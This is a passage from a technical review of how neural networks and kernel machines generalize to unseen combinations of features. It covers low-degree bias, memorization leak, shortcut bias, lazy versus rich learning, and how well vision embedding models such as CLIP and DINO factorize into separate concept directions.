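Abbe and colleagues prove that this preference for low-degree functions holds in a random features model, a network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. The proof assumes a target that depends on a few of many inputs, a very wide network and a suitable activation function. Each random unit has only a small component of any high-degree product, so representing a product of k of the d inputs requires output weights whose squares sum to the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, which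 avoids such products wherever an alternative with smaller weights fits the data. Random features models originated as approximations to kernel machines, so the preference does not require learned features.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. With 15 input bits and (−1, −1) withheld for the two relevant ones, a transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Ordinary multilayer networks showed a weaker preference and kept part of the true product. In the frozen-bit example, such a mixture has the form

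(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂

which gives (1 − 2α)x₂ on the unseen half. Its sign is right only if α is above one half. For transformers whose positions could draw only on earlier positions and had no explicit position codes, α was near zero for most placements of the two bits but reached 0.55 for one. Even then the unseen prediction was only about −0.1x₂, when the correct value was −x₂. The preference also weakened when there were few irrelevant bits. A transformer given only the four relevant bits of a four-bit product almost recovered the product with one bit frozen, but no longer did so once there were a few extra bits.

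*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) builds on the low-degree preference and identifies a case where it helps. If a few hidden variables generate the data, the favoured solution's degree is at most the number of those variables, however many inputs the network receives. Local learners have a similar exception when their data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

### Overcoming the preference

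Later experiments show that transformers can get the missing cases right if something besides the direct labels points to the rule. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated the test with (−1, −1) withheld. In each of five runs, an ordinary transformer scored 100% on the training combinations and 0% on the unseen one. They then added an adjustable mask that initially encouraged the interactions between positions that the task requires, and accuracy on the unseen combination rose to 100%.

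The mask's content made the difference, since random masks with the same number of parameters left accuracy at 0%. Initializing the transformer's ordinary weights with the same pattern of interactions did not help either, because training erased the pattern. The method requires someone to know in advance which inputs interact, and Ma and colleagues point out that this is harder to know in language than in logic.

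Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used an indirect signal instead. The task was to predict how a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of ones appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and Gray removed all direct training on one of them. Nearest-neighbour and Gaussian kernel methods provably give the wrong value for the missing entry, because every pattern one bit away has the opposite value.

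A small transformer trained to predict four successive steps found the missing value in 8 of 80 runs with short training, and in 47 of 60 with longer training on the entries where it had first failed. That entry had no labels, but a wrong value at one step led to errors in cells that did count at the next. Gray confirmed that one step does not determine the missing value, but two steps do. With a more complex rule and eight hidden entries, all ten runs succeeded when the transformer trained on four steps, and none did when it trained on one.

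## Addition, context and equivalence: what a fixed representation can extend

The preference for low-degree functions affects which rule a learner picks when several fit the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld ask which rules a learner with fixed features can extend to unseen combinations at all. Their theory covers Gaussian kernels of any width and very wide networks with random hidden weights, and it assumes nothing about the target.

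### Similarity that depends only on shared components

A component is one of the concept values that make up an input, such as the red of a red circle. A representation is compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs, given by the kernel, depends only on how many components they share. For coloured shapes, the kernel then has three values: κ₂ for a red circle and itself, κ₁ for a red circle and a red square, and κ₀ for a red circle and a blue square. Red is no more similar to orange than to blue, so a learner can use only shared components to generalize.

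A code with one unit per component has this property, and so does a Gaussian kernel applied to that code. Very wide networks with random hidden weights preserve the property, because the similarities in their hidden layers depend only on the similarities of their inputs.

For any kernel machine with such a representation, the prediction is a sum of values. There is one value for each of the input's components and one for each combination of them that occurred together in a training example. With two components, z₁ and z₂, this gives

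training pair: f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

new pair: f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

For pairs, the proof starts by writing the prediction as a sum of the similarities to all training examples, each multiplied by its coefficient. Every example contributes κ₀ times its coefficient. It contributes a further κ₁ − κ₀ times its coefficient if it shares the first component, and the same again if it shares the second. These contributions sum to a constant, a term that depends only on z₁ and a term that depends only on z₂. If the input is itself a training example, the prediction also includes f₁₂, which is that example's coefficient multiplied by κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀. A new pair lacks this term because no training example contains both of its components.

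As long as κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀ is above zero, the extra term lets the machine fit any training labels, including parity. The restriction applies only to unseen combinations. Duvenaud and colleagues' additive kernel, by contrast, can produce only additive functions even on its training data.

### Which tasks have an additive solution

Lippl and Stachenfeld apply the theorem to three tasks. In the addition task, each of two components has a hidden value between −4 and 4, and the target is the sum of the two values. In one version, the training set contains only pairs in which at least one value is 0. For the unseen pair (3, 4), a nearest-neighbour learner would predict 3.5, the average of the targets for the closest training pairs, (3, 0) and (0, 4). A kernel machine can in principle predict 7, because the target is a sum of one value per component.

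Each input in the context task consists of a context and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The first feature determines the correct category in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. The hardest version withholds from training, in both contexts, all nine feature pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The six training examples nearest to a withheld item are split evenly between the categories, so a nearest-neighbour learner has no basis for choosing one.

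No function that adds one value per component can solve this task, because the effect of each feature depends on the context. But the training set contains every pairing of a context with a single feature value, and the theorem allows a separate value for each of these pairings. One solution, with +1 for category 1 and −1 for category 2, is

f = f₁₂(context, feature 1) + f₁₃(context, feature 2)

where f₁₂ gives the first feature's category in context 1 and 0 in context 2, and f₁₃ gives 0 in context 1 and the second feature's category in context 2. The task becomes impossible for a kernel machine if several cues signal the same context and the training set never pairs some feature values with one of the cues. The machine would have to treat two cues as interchangeable, and it has no value for the missing pairing.

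The third task, transitive equivalence, is to judge whether two items belong to the same class. Suppose that A, B and C form one class and D, E and F another. A learner that knows A = B and B = C should infer A = C. Let positive outputs mean "same" and negative outputs "different", and suppose that the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all unseen. The machine's outputs for them are additive, so

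f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

The correct answers require a positive left side and a negative right side, which is impossible. The same conflict arose with *wig*, *leg*, *weg* and *lig*. Nearest neighbours also fail, because they reflect only how often A in first position and C in second position occurred in "same" pairs, regardless of the partner.

Transitive ordering looks similar but has an additive solution. If A > B and B > C, a learner should infer A > C, which it can do by giving each item a rank r and computing r(first) − r(second). Kernel machines usually solve this task, which Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) studied in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*. A nearest-neighbour method does not always solve it. Suppose the training set contains the adjacent pairs of the list A > B > C > D > E, in both orders. For B against D, the closest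 training pairs are (B, A), (B, C), (C, D) and (E, D), and their labels split two to two. The kernel machine still ranks B above D, because it learns different coefficients for the four pairs.

Even where an additive rule exists, the training data may not determine it. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) represents entities as positions and relations as steps between them. In its artificial worlds, a z step always leads to the same place as an x step followed by a y step. One training set included all three relations, but no z fact joined the two ends of a known x-then-y path, so many different z steps fitted the data equally well. Adding one z fact of that kind removed the ambiguity. After 2,000 more passes through the data, the simplest model answered 77.4% of the withheld z questions correctly, and two deeper versions answered all of them correctly. Without the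 extra fact, the three models scored between 2.6% and 10.9%.

### Memorization leak

A kernel machine can also miss an additive solution even when its training data determine that solution. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, and these usually spread the answer over every part of the representation that helps with the fit. Some of the answer then goes to the f₁₂ term, which is missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorization leak.

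Its size depends on how strongly the representation encodes single components compared with whole pairs. For two components, they measure this by

s = (κ₁ − κ₀)/(κ₂ − κ₀)

The representation encodes only the separate components at s = ½ and only whole pairs at s = 0, where the machine becomes a lookup table. For a Gaussian kernel on the code with one unit per component, s = g/(1 + g), where g is again the similarity of two inputs that differ in one component. For random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, by Cheng and Lippl (2026), gives a figure that corresponds to s of about 0.43.

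Suppose s = 0.4 and the training pair (3, 0) has a target of 3. The machine can assign this value to the component 3, to the pair (3, 0), or partly to each. The smallest weights divide it in the ratio s to 1 − 2s, here 2 to 1, so the component receives 2 and the pair receives 1. In the same way, the component 4 receives 2.67 of its 4. For the unseen pair (3, 4), the machine can add only the component values, so it predicts 4.67 instead of 7.

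More training data reduce the leak. Suppose the training set includes every pair that contains at least one of p chosen values. A component's value now contributes to p training pairs, whereas a pair's value still contributes to only one, so the component takes a larger share. If the chosen values average zero, and so do all the values in the task, every unseen sum shrinks by the factor

m = ps/(1 + (p − 2)s)

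| Training pairs contain at least one of | p | m at s = 0.4 | Prediction for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| −2, 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 5.60 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0.86 | 6.00 |
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 6.22 |

The formula is the same whether the unseen values lie inside or outside the range of the chosen ones. It also explains why the narrow Gaussian in the earlier table of faces predicted 0.3 instead of 3 for a face with glasses and a hat. This is the shrinkage for p = 1, where m equals g.

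Shrinkage matters when the task is to give a number. In classification it leaves the sign of the output unchanged, so the answer stays correct, though noise can change it more easily. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorization can even help simple networks with new combinations when the training data has many rare examples. The two findings are compatible because a network can reuse a memorized part in a new combination, but not a value stored for a whole combination.

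### Shortcut bias

The second failure, shortcut bias, occurs when some component predicts the training labels fairly well without being part of the rule. The smallest example is the earlier test with two colours and two shapes, labelled by colour. The training set contains a red square and a red circle, both labelled +1, and a blue square labelled −1. The unseen blue circle should be labelled −1.

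Labelling by shape, with +1 for circles and −1 for squares, would get two of the three training examples right. With s = 0.4 and a similarity of 0 for inputs that share nothing, the kernel machine's output for the blue circle is about −0.47, the sum of roughly −0.64 for blue and +0.16 for circle. The sign is right, but the circle term pulls the output towards the wrong label because the only training circle was red.

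In the context task, the pull can be strong enough to reverse the learner's answer. Withholding feature pairs makes category 1 more common in context 1 and category 2 more common in context 2. A learner can therefore get many training items right from the context alone and memorize the exceptions, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for every withheld item.

| Withheld feature pairs | Training items | Correct from context alone | Exceptions to memorize |
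|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 54 | 36 (67%) | 18 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 (56%) | 28 |
| 1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 34 |

On each version of the task, Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel machines classified either all the withheld items correctly or none. The correct solution relies on pairings of context and feature, so with nine pairs withheld, the machines succeeded only if the representation encoded pairs of components strongly relative to single components. The machines that failed put much more weight on the context and on full combinations of all three components. With four pairs or one withheld, a much wider range of representations succeeded.

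The depth of a random network affects this balance. As layers are added, the network encodes pairs more strongly at first and then more weakly, while its encoding of the full combination keeps growing stronger. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that a random ReLU network of infinite depth encodes only the full combination. Differences in depth or activation function can therefore make two networks that fit the same training set perfectly give opposite answers on every withheld item. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity may explain why studies disagree about whether separate codes for each concept help with unseen combinations.

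### Results for image networks

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced each component with a random image from a category, such as a handwritten 3. They trained convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, they trained vision transformers and residual networks, which are deeper convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. Both tasks used 40,000 training samples for the photographs. For the digits, the addition task used 20,000 and the context task used 30,000. They ran each experiment ten times, each time with a new random assignment of image categories to components.

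In the addition task, all three designs showed the predicted shrinkage. Their average outputs for unseen pairs rose roughly linearly with the true sum, but with a slope below 1. The trend was noisier for the residual networks and vision transformers, which also did not fit their training data perfectly. Larger values of p brought the slope closer to 1. Whether the unseen values lay inside or outside the trained range made little systematic difference, except that the convolutional networks did worse outside the range when p was 4.

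The position of the images also mattered. Digits placed close together produced a lower s inside the convolutional networks, because a small filter that covers parts of two digits at once tends to respond to the pair. Moving the digits apart raised the slope on unseen pairs without systematically changing accuracy on new images of trained pairs. Residual networks showed the same effect, and vision transformers showed a much weaker one.

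In the context task, all three designs scored above chance with one or four feature pairs withheld and below chance with nine. A sum of values for components and trained combinations accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' outputs, although their design does not require such a sum. These networks generally put a large weight on the context cue, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

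### When a network behaves like a kernel machine

The theorem assumes that the features stay fixed and training adjusts only how the machine combines them. Whether this describes an ordinary network depends on how much its hidden layers change during training. Researchers measure this change with the neural tangent kernel, which scores two inputs by how much a small training step on one would alter the output for the other. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines learning as lazy if this kernel stays constant throughout training, which in effect makes the network a kernel machine. It defines learning as rich if the kernel changes, which is also called feature learning.

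Large width and large initial weights favour the lazy, or kernel, regime, while small initial weights favour feature learning. The learning rate and the scaling of the output layer also matter. A network may switch regimes during training. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, who interpret grokking as a switch from the lazy regime to feature learning. In grokking, a network generalizes only long after it has fitted its training data.

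Feature learning can help networks generalize on transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and varied only the size of the initial weights. With large initial weights, the networks fitted the training pairs but failed on unseen ones, as the theorem implies. With very small initial weights, they generalized correctly. Training from small weights favours solutions with few distinct features, so the networks used the same hidden units for overlapping pairs such as (A, B) and (B, C). Those units had identical weights for A, B and C, so they also responded correctly to (A, C). In effect, the network had learned a code for the class, much as Hinton's network gave similar codes to people with similar relatives.

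*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes a similar contrast for XOR, the two-bit version of parity. Only rich networks generalized to a region of the input space that was missing from the training data. Favero found that deep convolutional networks held in the lazy regime could not efficiently learn functions built up over several levels, even when another network with a matching structure had generated them.

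Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, used a stricter test, in which a network must judge whether two symbols are the same when neither appeared in training. By their approximation, a rich network reaches about 97% accuracy after training on five symbols, regardless of how many numbers encode each symbol. For lazy networks, their upper bound on the error stays low only if the number of training symbols grows with the square of how many numbers encode each one. In simulations, lazier networks needed many more symbols. But the richest network, which did the most feature learning, performed worst at judging whether two photographs showed the same kind of object, possibly because it overfitted.

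Feature learning does not remove shortcut bias either. Lippl and Stachenfeld's rich ReLU networks solved the context task with one or four feature pairs withheld, but with nine withheld they relied on the context shortcut and failed.

Networks can also keep mixing rules with memorization when training changes their hidden layers. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) analysed linear networks trained from small initial weights on inputs that combined a few reusable features with a separate unit for each item. With three binary features, four examples chosen at random from the eight possible have a 91% chance of being enough to determine the part of the rule that uses only those features. Yet ordinary networks never learned to rely on the reusable features alone, and modular networks did so only if their division into modules matched the structure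 of the data exactly.

The image networks were not in the kernel regime. In the convolutional networks trained on addition, s for the neural tangent kernel changed substantially during training. A higher initial s was generally associated with a steeper slope on unseen pairs, but the slopes did not follow the formula for m. The theory therefore predicts the direction of these effects in such networks but not their size. Convolutional networks could also exceed the limits set by the theorem. On a version of transitive equivalence with digits, they failed completely when the two digits overlapped but improved as the digits moved apart.

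Real representations also depart from the theory's starting definition, because they usually encode some components as more alike than others. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 networks from earlier research that had been trained to separate properties such as shape and position when encoding images of simple shapes. Averaged over many versions of each task, predictions from these representations were close to additive on unseen combinations, and none of the representations supported transitive equivalence. But s did not predict the error on addition, probably because the representations treated nearby positions as similar.

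Cheng and Lippl extended the theory to language models with an ordering task that contains one exception. In a list of nine items, each item beats the next, but item 6 also beats item 4. A kernel machine learns a rank for every item and stores the training pairs separately. The exception distorts the ranks, pushing items 1 to 3 down and items 7 to 9 up. The machine may wrongly rank item 7 above item 3, depending on the representation and on how strongly training penalizes large weights. It never makes this mistake on a list without exceptions.

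Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on such lists, with sports teams or poker hands as the items. The models generally ordered unseen pairs within the top or bottom group better than chance, but results for pairs across the exception varied, and some were systematically wrong. Cheng and Lippl also trained only the final layer, which leaves the features fixed, as the theory assumes. As they increased the penalty on changing that layer's weights, the answer for items 3 and 7 eventually reversed, while accuracy on items 1 and 3 fell but never dropped below chance.

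## Coloured shapes and photographs: how many combinations an image model must see

Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory assumes that an input's components are already represented separately. An image network receives only pixels, so it has to learn any such separation during training. Experiments since 2021 have shown that a network that encodes each concept separately can still fail on unseen combinations, contrary to what many researchers expected. They have also shown that more varied combinations in the training data help more than extra images of the same combinations.

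### Separate codes are not enough

A representation is disentangled if different parts of it encode different concepts, for example one number for an object's size and another for its horizontal position. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) proposed that a model with such a representation should be able to recombine values it has already learned. Much of the research on disentanglement used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then redraw the image from that list.

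Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, compared easier and harder ways of withholding combinations from training. If images vary in shape, colour, size and position, an easy test might withhold one full combination, such as a small red heart in the top left corner. A harder test might withhold a whole range of combinations, such as all red hearts, whatever their size and position. Highly disentangled autoencoders succeeded on the easy kind of test but failed on the harder kind.

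Montero and colleagues got the same result when they supplied perfectly disentangled codes directly, so the compression step did not cause it. A network can therefore receive "red" and "heart" as separate inputs and still fail to draw a red heart, as the ordinary drawing network did in Wiedemer and colleagues' experiments.

Schott and colleagues tested a wider set of 17 learning approaches in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021). *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by Montero and colleagues, notes that these approaches had moderate success on some artificial images but did much worse on more realistic images and harder tests. Earlier reports of success may have come from tests that left out very few combinations.

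Camposampiero and colleagues explain that the choice of test matters because a network can pass some tests without separating colour from shape. If only the small red heart in the corner is missing from training, the network still sees other red hearts, so it can pass with a single joint feature for "red heart". If all red hearts are missing, it never learns that joint feature. On two datasets of simple shapes, most of their models scored close to 100% when every pair of values had occurred in training, but struggled when some pairs had not.

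### A grid of colours and shapes

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) took two concepts with n values each, which gives n² possible pairs, and withheld some of the pairs from training. Each value appeared in k training pairs, so the training set covered nk pairs and left n(n − k) unseen.

With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, the training set could contain these pairs:

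| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Unseen |
| Blue | Unseen | Training | Training |
| Green | Training | Unseen | Training |

Each pair appears in many images that differ in other ways, such as position or background, and the network must predict both values. Uselis and colleagues mainly used the residual network ResNet-50, with a separate linear output layer for each concept. Their figures are optimistic because they gave the networks favourable conditions, and even chose the training checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the unseen pairs.

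A nearest-neighbour learner that copies both labels from the closest training image must get at least one wrong, because no training image has both correct values. Its accuracy, averaged over the two concepts, therefore can't exceed 50%. This holds for any representation, however well it separates colour from shape. To do better, the learner would need a separate feature for each concept, like the hat feature in the faces example.

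In basic tests of this kind, the trained networks were almost perfect on new images of trained pairs, but accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen pairs. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell relatively little, with drops ranging from 3% for the orientation of abstract shapes to 17% for the colour of objects in simple 3D scenes. But for coloured handwritten digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits.

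A score below chance suggests that colour misled the network. When n = 3 and k = 2, each colour occurs with only two of the three digits. A network that uses colour as a clue learns to rule out the third digit, which is the correct answer for the unseen pair. This is another case of shortcut bias, and the question about Colin's father posed the same difficulty.

### More images or more combinations

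Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M and found that most pairs were absent, even though the dataset contains 400 million captioned images. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" rarely or never occurred.

Accuracy on unseen pairs remained 60–80% below accuracy on trained pairs even when the training set was increased, with more images of the same pairs, from 7,500 to 30,000 images for two datasets and to as many as 120,000 for two others. However, this experiment used n = 3 and k = 1, so each colour occurred with only one digit, and a model cannot learn from any number of such images whether the label "seven" refers to the shape or the colour. Extra images also did not help in a test on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, and this is stronger evidence because the test used k = 2.

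Adding pairs helped, even when the number of images stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs for networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Dataset | Training pairs per value | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
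| Abstract shapes | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

Doubling the coverage of the coloured digits raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 percentage points. Doubling the number of images of abstract shapes did not improve the vision transformer. (More data and larger networks are enough for some synthetic task families, which a later section covers.)

Accuracy also rose with the number of values n. When only one pair per value is missing, this is easy to explain, because a colour that rules out one digit in ten is a much weaker clue to the digit than a colour that rules out one in three. But accuracy also rose with n when k stayed fixed, even though the training pairs then made up a smaller share of the grid. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the percentage of pairs seen in training.

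### Changing the network instead of the data

Camposampiero and colleagues compared standard designs with one that uses a separate network for each concept. Across six datasets, the separate networks beat the strongest standard design by 21.38% on average. But they also added 300–600% to the number of parameters, so the researchers developed a compromise called Attribute Invariant Networks. These have a separate first layer for each concept and share almost everything after it, which adds only 6.4–16% to the number of parameters.

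The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations for four of the datasets. An answer counts as correct only if every concept is right.

| Dataset | Standard ResNet-18 | Separate first layers | Fully separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographs of objects) | 41.59% | 54.02% | 70.76% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.30% | 66.23% | 76.12% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.90% | 43.90% | 46.70% |
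| CLEVR (rendered objects) | 24.68% | 54.30% | 53.98% |

Uselis and colleagues tried to help the networks by training both output layers on one shared network, which was meant to encourage it to reuse features, but separate networks did better here. Separation prevents the colour labels from shaping the features for digits, but the digit network can still use colour as a clue because colour is visible in the image. This may be why even fully separate networks made many errors. Training for up to 240 times as many steps gave similar results.

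### Why a decodable concept may not transfer

A network could fail on an unseen pair because its representation has lost the relevant information, or because the information is there but in a place where the output layer gives the wrong answer. To distinguish these explanations, Uselis and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on each network's representation, this time with images of all the pairs. If such a classifier can identify a concept in new images, the concept is decodable.

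They also measured how close each representation came to a linear factorization, in which an image's vector is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. Their measure is an R², which equals 1 if these sums reproduce the representation exactly. As coverage rose, the networks went through three phases:

| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy of new classifiers trained on all pairs | Linear factorization | Original network on unseen pairs |
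|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Largely absent | About chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Beginning to appear | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | No further gain | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, both concepts are fully decodable, yet the original network still makes many mistakes on unseen pairs. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The three training examples are a blue circle at (0, 0), an orange circle at (1, 0) and a blue square at (0, 1). The boundary that separates orange from blue with the widest margin is the vertical line x = 0.5, halfway between the two circles.

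Now suppose the network places the unseen orange square at (0.4, 2). This point is left of the line, so the classifier labels it blue. Colour is still decodable, because the slanted line x + 0.3y = 0.65 separates the two orange shapes from the two blue ones. But a learner needs the orange square in its training set to find that slanted line.

In a linear factorization, the step from blue to orange is the same for squares as for circles, so the orange square must be at (1, 1), where the original boundary labels it correctly. High decodability thus shows that a suitable boundary exists, but not that training on a subset of the pairs will find it.

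### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is an exact linear factorization and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two training pairs per value are enough to train a linear classifier that is correct on all n(n − 2) unseen pairs.

The grid of coloured shapes above shows how the proof works. Averaging the representations of all images of one pair removes the effects of position and background. The average for red circles is then the red vector plus the circle vector, apart from a constant. The six training pairs give six such equations, which together determine every unseen sum. For example:

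red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

The circle vector and the blue vector both cancel out. Mahajan and colleagues used the same arithmetic for waterbirds and landbirds. With k = 1, the calculation is impossible because no two training pairs share a value.

Independence matters because the classifier has to read the values back from the sum. If the step from blue to red were the same vector as the step from circle to square, red circles and blue squares would have identical representations. Uselis and colleagues note that full independence is impossible when a concept has too many values for the number of dimensions.

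For ten colours and ten digits, the proposition requires two colours per digit. In the experiments, ResNet-50 reached only 66.0% with four colours per digit and needed about eight to reach 95.1%. The two results are compatible because the proposition assumes that the representation is already additive. A network that starts from random weights also has to learn such a representation, and training on a small set of pairs does not ensure that it will.

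### What pre-training adds

A network pre-trained on other images might already have an additive representation. Uselis and colleagues tested this with several pre-trained models, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They left the models unchanged, recovered the vector for each concept value from two training pairs per value, and used these vectors to classify unseen pairs.

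On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on some concepts, but no model reached the 100% that an exact linear factorization would give. CLIP was best at colour, and DINOv2 was best at properties such as shape, size and orientation. On the MPI3D photographs, all the models were nearly perfect on colour but worse on shape.

Small classifiers trained on the same frozen representations still needed varied combinations to generalize well. On the abstract shapes, a nonlinear classifier on a large DINO model scored 70% on unseen pairs when training covered 25% of the grid, and 95% when it covered 93%. With CLIP, the scores were 64% and 84%.

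All the pre-trained models that Uselis and colleagues tested did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, pre-trained models generally did worse than those trained from scratch. But Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train their pre-trained networks on the restricted combinations, which may have overwritten useful features. Uselis and colleagues kept the features fixed, and some of their models had much broader pre-training.

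### When linear factorization is necessary

The 2025 proposition shows that a linear factorization is sufficient for a good classifier to exist. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask whether it is also necessary. They consider a fixed network that turns images into vectors, and a linear readout that names the value of each concept. They then retrain only the readout on different sets of combinations, and set three requirements:

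- Divisibility: for every combination of values, there is a region of the representation space that the readout labels with exactly those values.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any of the allowed training sets is correct on all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for each concept's values on every input.

Divisibility alone requires a representation to have at least m dimensions to distinguish all combinations of m concepts, however many values each concept has. A plane is therefore too small for three binary concepts, as the earlier count of seven regions showed.

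For binary concepts and standard training, all three requirements together imply that the representation must be a linear factorization and that the directions for different concepts must be orthogonal (at right angles). Changing an object's colour then does not move its vector along the direction for shape.

Standard training can mislabel an unseen combination if the representation is additive but the shape and colour directions are not at right angles. If the blue square in the earlier sketch moves to (0.6, 1) and the orange square to (1.6, 1), the step from blue to orange is still the same for both shapes, but the grid leans to the right. When the orange square is missing from training, the widest-margin boundary leans with the grid and labels the orange square correctly. When the blue square is missing, the boundary is x = 0.5, so the blue square is labelled orange.

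The 2026 result is consistent with the 2025 proposition because it is about the classifier that standard training produces, while the proposition is only that a suitable classifier can be built from the recovered vectors.

### How the proof works, and what it assumes

The necessity proof relies on the known result that, when a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual classification loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes and cuts it in half.

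One allowed kind of training set consists of a starting combination and, for each concept, one example that differs from it only in that concept. If the starting combination is a blue circle, the orange circle is the only orange example, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some training set of this kind, and stability requires the readout to be the same for all of them. Every combination must therefore lie exactly on the edge of the margin, so an object's colour score can't depend on its shape.

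Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest line from the lone example always runs to the example that differs only in colour. The step from blue to orange is therefore the same for every shape, which gives the linear factorization. Changing the shape must leave the colour score unchanged, so the step for shape is at right angles to the step for colour.

The converse also holds for binary concepts. If the representation is additive with orthogonal directions, a single pair of training examples that differ only in colour is enough to determine the correct colour boundary, because any other difference between the two classes only adds to the distance between them. With m concepts, the 2ᵐ possible combinations split into 2ᵐ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in a given concept, so any set of 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must contain at least one such pair for each concept.

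Stability is the most demanding assumption. Without it, a representation can allow perfect linear classification of every combination and still be far from additive. Uselis and colleagues construct examples with R² as low as 0.32, in which points can move freely within their regions as long as they don't cross a boundary. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a system that always names the right colour but does so with somewhat different confidence after each retraining.

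The assumption of a fixed network also doesn't match practice. Developers normally train an image model once, on one dataset, and the choice of combinations in that dataset affects the representation as well as the readout. The claim in the title that compositional generalization "requires" this geometry therefore applies to an ideal case, and how closely real models approach that case has to be measured.

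### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues examined many versions of CLIP and DINO, as well as SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on images and captions. Each of their three main datasets varies four to seven concepts. To measure linear factorization, they kept only the part of each representation that helps identify these concepts, and rescaled it so that all directions varied equally. Without rescaling, one dominant direction can make R² misleadingly high. In an artificial example where the representations contained no information about one of the two concepts, R² was 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

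The pre-trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline, so sums of separate concept vectors account for a moderate part of these representations. Directions for different concepts were also close to orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09–0.12 (0 means orthogonal), compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Directions within the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.53–0.55.

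Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others, and the relationship appeared on all three datasets. It persisted when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where nearly all models were close to perfect. This is a correlation across models, so better pre-training might improve both measures without one causing the other.

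CLIP can also classify images without any new training. Its text network turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector, which acts as a linear classifier for images. Uselis and colleagues used this method on ImageNet-AO, a dataset of adjective-noun pairs that are unlikely to have occurred together in training captions. Models with a higher R² again did better. The contrast in directions was weaker here. For one large CLIP model, the average similarity was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

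A model could score perfectly on such a test and still miss part of what people mean by a new combination. Uselis and colleagues illustrate their problem with a picture of a cat on a person and the much rarer picture of a person on a cat. A model that only has to detect a cat and a person can represent both pictures with the same sum of two vectors. To tell the pictures apart, it must also encode which is on top, just as a representation of "John loves the girl" must encode who loves whom.

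## SCAN: following commands that use a known word in a new way

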